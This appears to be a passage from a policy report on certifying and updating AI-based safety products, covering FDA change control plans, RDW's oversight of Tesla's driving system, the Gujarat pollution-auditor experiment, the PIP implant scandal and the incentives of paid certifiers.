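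The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe each intended change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, measure its performance and deliver the update. It also sets acceptance criteria, and an update that fails them cannot go ahead under the plan.

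An update plan approved by the FDA is more demanding than a general promise to improve the product. A plan for software that finds tumours in scans might let the maker retrain it on images from more types of scanner, as long as it misses no more tumours than before in any patient group. The maker could not use that plan to make the software detect a different disease. The weakness is that the FDA relies on the maker to run the tests honestly, because it approves the protocol in advance and doesn't normally review each result before patients are exposed to the new version.

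UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles and has been in force since January 2021. An approval authority first assesses the manufacturer's software update management system, which is its process for identifying, testing, documenting and delivering updates. The certificate for that system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must also determine whether each update affects a type-approved system. If it does, the authority decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or more assessment is needed.

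The regulation also provides for a software identification number linked to the type approval, so an inspector can check which approved software a car has. If an update fails halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules deal well with unauthorised or interrupted updates. They are less useful against a new driving error in a correctly installed network, because the number does not show how well the version drives.

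UL Solutions emphasises monitoring and recertification because AI systems can learn and adapt. A UL 3115 certificate covers a specific version, so strictly read, it would not cover any later one. But a maker that releases monthly updates would produce about a dozen versions between yearly surveillance visits. Buyers need to know whether the maker has to report each one, and how large a change must be before UL Solutions reassesses the product.

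### What RDW did after approving Tesla's system

The AI Act's assessment procedures do not currently apply to vehicles, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, so Article 43(4) does not govern Tesla's updates. The Dutch authority RDW monitors Tesla's system under vehicle law instead.

Tesla has to report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). RDW has increased the frequency to monthly for now. It analyses the data and can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla.

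By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system installed, and RDW knew of no relevant incidents. At that pace, roughly 360,000 kilometres a day, the cars would cover about 11 million kilometres between monthly reports and 130 million between annual ones. Monthly reports therefore give RDW a much earlier chance to notice a gradual problem, such as drivers responding more slowly each month.

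If the reports were complete, zero incidents in 24 million kilometres would mean the true rate is probably below one per 8 million kilometres. But RDW does not define "relevant" in its explanation. The calculation also treats the whole distance as evidence about one system. If Tesla had installed three versions over that distance, each driven equally far, the limit for any one version would be one incident per 2.7 million kilometres or so.

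In late November, RDW again reported no relevant incidents that had required it to intervene. San Vicente (2026), in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »*, notes that the figure of 24 million kilometres still dates from June. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) adds that no figures are available for how often drivers had to take over, and warns that the system may have made mistakes that did not lead RDW to intervene. A near miss is useful evidence about the car even if the driver brakes in time to prevent an incident.

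RDW also assesses changes to the system. On 3 November it approved the lower speed margin and the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which it says will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. The name matters for safety because a driver who believes that a car is fully self-driving may watch the road less.

According to 凤凰网, RDW concluded that the changes would not harm the way the system works or the car drives, and would have no unexpected effects. It left the approval document unchanged because the same conditions still applied, and informed the nine other EU countries that had adopted its approval by then. By 1 December there were 11, so one authority's judgement about an update now affects drivers in a dozen countries.

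Afonso reported that Tesla had requested these changes. RDW said the new name was the company's own initiative, but *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) links it to Germany's complaint about the old one. Both can be true, since Tesla wanted Germany's vote. Outside criticism and the coming EU vote therefore seem to have prompted the best-known correction since the approval, and nothing published suggests that the monthly reports did.

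If Tesla also makes the changes the European Commission still wants, the distance driven up to June will be evidence about a version even further behind the current one.

### Should every update wait for a new assessment?

In the United States, Tesla can send updates to cars without asking an authority first. Makers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them afterwards, as RDW explains. American drivers can therefore receive both safety fixes and new faults sooner than Europeans.

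Suppose 1,000 of these presses each run for 4,000 hours a year, with a hand under the moving ram once every 100 hours. Over three months, the old camera would miss 100 of 10,000 hands and the new one 70. A three-month assessment that left the update unchanged would therefore result in 30 more missed hands than immediate release. But immediate release would also cause 20 misses, all of hands in white gloves, that the old camera would have avoided.

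A regression test that takes two days is much easier to justify. The delay would add fewer than one missed hand on average, and the maker might discover the problem with white gloves before it affected any worker. The maker could then correct the network or keep the old version in factories that use those gloves.

The maker could also run both versions on each press and stop the ram if either detects a hand. In the example, this would miss only the 500 hands in 100,000 that both versions miss, fewer than either misses alone. It needs more computing power and would probably cause more needless stops, but workers would benefit from the fix without losing the old version's protection.

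Reassessing every update would also cost small makers more per product. If each assessment cost €60,000, a maker with 1,000 cameras in use would pay €60 per camera, while one with 50 would pay €1,200. The smaller company would have a strong reason to hold its improvements for one update a year, and its customers would use cameras with known faults in the meantime.

Authorities can reduce the delay by matching the check to the change. A lower speed limit restricts what a system may do without changing the trained network, so an assessor can examine the likely effects fairly quickly. A retrained network needs a regression test, however small its maker considers the change. For an urgent fix, an authority could allow release to a few machines first and require the maker to restore the old version if results get worse. On the press, a staged release works only if a second sensor, such as a light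 curtain, records the hands that the camera misses.

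## How reliable have paid certifiers been?

The maker of the press camera would normally choose its own certifier and pay the fee. If that certifier refuses a certificate, the maker can take the camera and the yearly fees for surveillance to another certifier. The worker at the press depends on the result but has no part in the contract. A certifier can please its customer without lying, by accepting a definition of normal use that leaves out gloves or agreeing that 3,000 trials are enough.

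Certifiers also have an incentive to be strict, since buyers will stop trusting a certificate if bad products carry it. Outsiders rarely repeat a certifier's work, so it is hard to tell which incentive is stronger. The best evidence comes from a different industry, where researchers arranged for certifiers' work to be repeated.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the regulator.

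Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid on average only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

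The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their results were close to the engineers' results.

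Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect repeat measurements. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 percent. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. They reported that dust from boilers was between three quarters of the limit and the limit at 73 percent of plants. The engineers found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

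Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the difference was not simply that the new system attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was small. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the average reduction look larger, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

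The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the effect could fade over time, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### How far the result applies to products

Duflo and colleagues believe that third-party auditors in every market face this conflict of interest, or at least poor incentives. They are more cautious about whether their numbers apply elsewhere, and there are good reasons to be cautious about applying them to the press camera. A large certifier has a better-known name to protect than a small audit firm in Gujarat. Its fee may also cover the cost of the work, although this is hard to judge when the certifier does not publish what it does.

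The problem may be worse for AI products in another respect. The Gujarat auditors had to compare a measurement with a fixed limit, so the engineers could show that a report was false. If a certifier only has to decide whether robustness is "appropriate", it can be lenient without writing anything false, and nobody can prove it wrong by repeating a measurement. Honest reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant, whereas a maker that fails a voluntary assessment can usually still sell the camera.

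If the certificate gives a number, repeating a small part of the test can expose serious errors. Suppose the certified rate is at most 1 missed hand in 10,000, but the camera actually misses 1 in 100. A second team that stages 300 reaches has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss. Smaller exaggerations take more reaches to detect. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the second team needs about 6,000 reaches for the same chance.

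### The PIP breast implants

The best-known European failure of a paid certifier involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). It sold nearly a million breast implants filled with substandard gel between 2001 and 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body.

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design of PIP's silicone implants and issued a certificate in March 2004, 19 days after PIP submitted the design. The design file named Nusil gel, but PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. French inspectors discovered the substitution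 in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and a court later convicted its managers of fraud.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks over a slightly longer period, none of which found a breach of the rules.

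A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body. It ruled that:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records.
- It did have a duty to be alert, and had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.
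- Its role was to protect patients, but national law determined whether it owed them compensation.

The last point allowed results to differ between countries. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that German courts had rejected such claims before the ruling. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

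French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court held the company liable in 2013, and it had to pay victims €5.8 million in advance. An appeal court then found that it had done its duty, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that decision and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked PIP's purchasing department during audits from November 2004 onwards. The Cour de cassation ruled in 2023 that they should have noticed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 of the implants that year. The court called this an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. It still annulled part of the lower court's decision, which had blamed TÜV Rheinland for the whole period since April 2001 even though the auditors should have noticed the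 problem only in November 2004.

TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was complicated because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, allow for stocks and cancelled orders, and work out how much gel the finished implants needed. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured at about the same rate as other makers' until late 2009, so complaints gave no warning. The second point is a useful caution against relying on accident reports. The first is less convincing, because an auditor should ask why a company has not bought an ingredient for a whole year, even if the full calculation is difficult.

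Patients pursued the certifier partly because nobody else could pay. The manufacturer's insurance covered only €3 million, or about €460 per victim (*Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*). In 2023 an appeal court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In January 2024 another ruling ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs (Implant Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024). The company's lawyer recommended an appeal. French courts considered the certifier's liability twice more that year. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), conclude that the certifier is liable for failing to make unannounced or prompted inspections when it should have, if those inspections could have revealed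 the defect.

A press maker could deceive its certifier in much the same way, by submitting a camera with a carefully trained network and shipping a cheaper one. An announced audit of the company's procedures might never reveal this. For little more than the cost of a camera, the certifier could buy one from an ordinary dealer and compare its software and lens with the certified version.

After the PIP scandal, the EU made unannounced audits compulsory for many medical devices. The TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV certifiers, wrote in *Medizinprodukte* that the European Commission now wants to abolish most of these audits, and it objected. The association is not neutral, because its members earn money from audits, but the PIP case supports its objection.

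### What is known about approved medical AI

Medicine also has the best public record of approved AI products. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 radiology AI products with the CE marking and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with a larger market.

| | First review (2020) | Update (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Products with the CE marking | 100 | 173 |
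| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of effects beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Studies independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |

Effects beyond accuracy include changes to doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. The evidence has improved a lot, but a third of these products on sale in 2023 still had no published study.

These figures do not directly measure the quality of notified bodies, which may have seen good data that the makers never published. Some of these products may also never have had an outside check, because the older EU directive let makers of some low-risk software apply the CE marking without a notified body.

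The FDA is a useful comparison because it is a public regulator. It charges applicants fees, but they cannot take a rejected device to a rival. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or about 6 percent, in 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. Replacing paid certifiers with a public authority would therefore not prevent every faulty product from reaching patients.

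The two records don't establish which system is safer. Published studies and recalls measure different things, and this report has no European count equivalent to the FDA's. A recall means that someone found a fault and acted on it, so a regulator that looks harder can have more recalls even if the products it oversees are better.

### Does certification itself make products safer?

Neither PIP nor the medical records can show how reliable paid certifiers have been. PIP is one case, and people know about it because it went badly wrong. Nobody has a list of dangerous products that makers quietly improved after a certifier objected. The radiology reviews cover only CE-marked products, so they can't compare certified products with uncertified ones.

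Even a comparison between factories could mislead. If factories with certified press cameras had half as many injuries as factories without them, certification may have made the cameras better, but companies that pay for certified equipment may also train their workers better and replace worn brakes sooner. Makers of poor cameras may also never apply, in which case the certificate would help buyers identify better cameras without improving the cameras themselves.

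The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by assigning plants at random, but it compared two kinds of audit and had no unaudited group, so it shows that better incentives can improve auditing, not how much auditing itself helps. A similar trial for products could offer free certification to a random half of the small makers that apply, then test all the applicants' products a year later. Regulators could also compare products just inside and just outside a category that requires a notified body, although makers sometimes redesign products to avoid such categories.

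### UL Solutions' several roles

UL Solutions wrote UL 3115, assesses products against it, and sells training, advice and verification of marketing claims. Experience in one role can help in another, as when engineers who assess products learn which criteria are unclear. But each role gives the company a reason to be lenient in the others. A very strict requirement could reduce demand for certificates, and an assessor may find it awkward to reject a design that follows a colleague's advice.

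ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, addresses the second problem. It bars a certifier from consulting for its clients on the design or manufacture of the products it certifies, though it allows general training that does not provide one company with its own solution. Staff who did such consulting elsewhere must stay out of the certification decision for a set period, often two years. The certifier must also continually identify threats to its impartiality and give outside interests a way to comment on them.

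For the press camera, an assessor could therefore explain that the evidence on gloves is inadequate. If the assessor also designed the new training set, they would be judging their own work when the camera came back. UL Solutions describes the assessment as independent, but its overview does not explain how it separates advice from certification. It does not appear to have published an impartiality policy specific to UL 3115 or announced accreditation for this scheme. Its general policies may well cover this, but a buyer should ask whether anyone at UL Solutions advised the maker and whether an accreditation body supervises this particular service.

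The impartiality rules do not solve the first problem, because ISO/IEC 17065 allows certifiers to write their own schemes. A consensus standard would take part of that control away from UL Solutions by putting it to a committee vote. That vote is a real safeguard, but ULSE, the non-profit that would run the committee, was UL Solutions' controlling shareholder when the company went public in 2024, so it has had a financial interest in the certifier's success.

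### Can assessors judge AI?

An honest assessor may still miss the grey glove through lack of skill. Accreditation is meant to prevent this. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and staff qualifications, and watches its assessors at work. It repeats these checks periodically and can suspend or withdraw accreditation.

European accreditation bodies recommend ISO/IEC 17065 for assessors who carry out the AI Act's own notified-body procedure, because they have to assess both the product's documentation and the quality system. For some product laws that rely on quality systems, they recommend ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management-system auditors. These auditors must also know enough about the product "to make professional judgments related to product requirements". Jacobs and colleagues consider these requirements adequate, though they work for an accreditation body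 and would be assessing their own field.

The two standards are general and were not written for neural networks. The AI Act also requires a notified body to have staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and computing, but someone has to decide what that means. For the press camera, an assessor should have skills that a computer science degree does not guarantee, such as recognising that 30,000 video frames are not 30,000 independent trials and that a test set the developers have already used is weak evidence.

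A more direct test would give several certifiers the same camera with a planted fault, such as a network that misses grey gloves and a test report written to hide this. The accreditation body could then see which certifiers found the fault. Testing laboratories already take part in similar comparisons, in which each measures the same sample. One well-prepared camera could test many certifiers, which would help answer objections they might raise about the expense.

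It is unclear how many notified bodies, if any, EU countries have designated under the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might begin only in early 2027, once the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary legal acts. It warned that existing notified bodies for medical devices might need a completely new designation. The trade publication Medtech Insight reported, in *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate them.

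If the process starts in January 2027, authorities and makers will have about 19 months before the requirements for AI in products apply. If designation takes a year, assessors would have seven months for the first products. Ten notified bodies that each finish two assessments a month could complete 140 in that time. If 500 products needed an assessment, most would have to wait, although products already on sale could stay on sale if their design was unchanged.

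The press maker would not join this queue, because its camera now falls under the Machinery Regulation, which has its own notified bodies. But those bodies need people with the same skills. A shortage also makes it easier for an assessor to refuse a certificate, because a maker cannot easily threaten to go elsewhere if every other assessor has a waiting list. But an assessor with a long queue has less time to ask why the test pictures contain no gloves.

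### What keeps certifiers honest

Certifiers have several answers to the charge that they depend on their customers, and all have some merit. The most common is that they need to protect their reputation. If presses with a certified camera kept injuring people, buyers would eventually stop paying extra for the mark. But reputations suffer slowly when failures are rare or hidden. It took more than seven years for anyone to expose PIP's gel, and TÜV Rheinland remains a major certifier. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, where each firm has more to lose, but that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

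Accreditation means that another organisation checks the certifier. It is most useful against poor procedures and unqualified staff. The Gujarat auditors were also certified and could lose that status, yet their reports were often false because nobody regularly repeated their measurements. Supervisors who mainly read files may miss a certifier whose paperwork is in order but whose findings are false.

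Liability can compensate victims as well as influence certifiers' behaviour. Suppose leniency towards one press maker earns a certifier €60,000 and creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €10 million judgment. The expected cost is €10,000, so leniency is still profitable. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is €100,000 and leniency loses money. The strength of the deterrent depends on how likely victims are to discover the mistake, prove it and win. The PIP litigation has lasted more than a decade and produced different results in neighbouring countries, which weakens the deterrent considerably. The deterrent is stronger if the certifier publishes what it examined, because an injured worker can compare that record with the facts.

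Competition between assessors can reward speed and better expertise, but it can also reward leniency, especially when customers see the price and the result while nobody sees the quality of the work. In Gujarat, 42 firms competed in the first year of the experiment, and plants could buy reports for less than an honest audit cost. Competing assessors would be more useful if someone other than the maker paid them to repeat a random sample of each other's tests. This would not require assigning every product to an assessor at random, which would be difficult while few assessors have the necessary skills.

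Some assessors have disappointed makers, as TÜV Rheinland did with the safe.trAIn safety case and the IFA did with the table saw. No certificate depended on the train assessment, but Altendorf wanted to sell its saw. The accident insurers behind the IFA pay for treatment and pensions when a worker loses a finger. An assessor owned by such insurers has a financial reason to find faults, such as a failure to detect a gloved hand, before a machine goes on sale.
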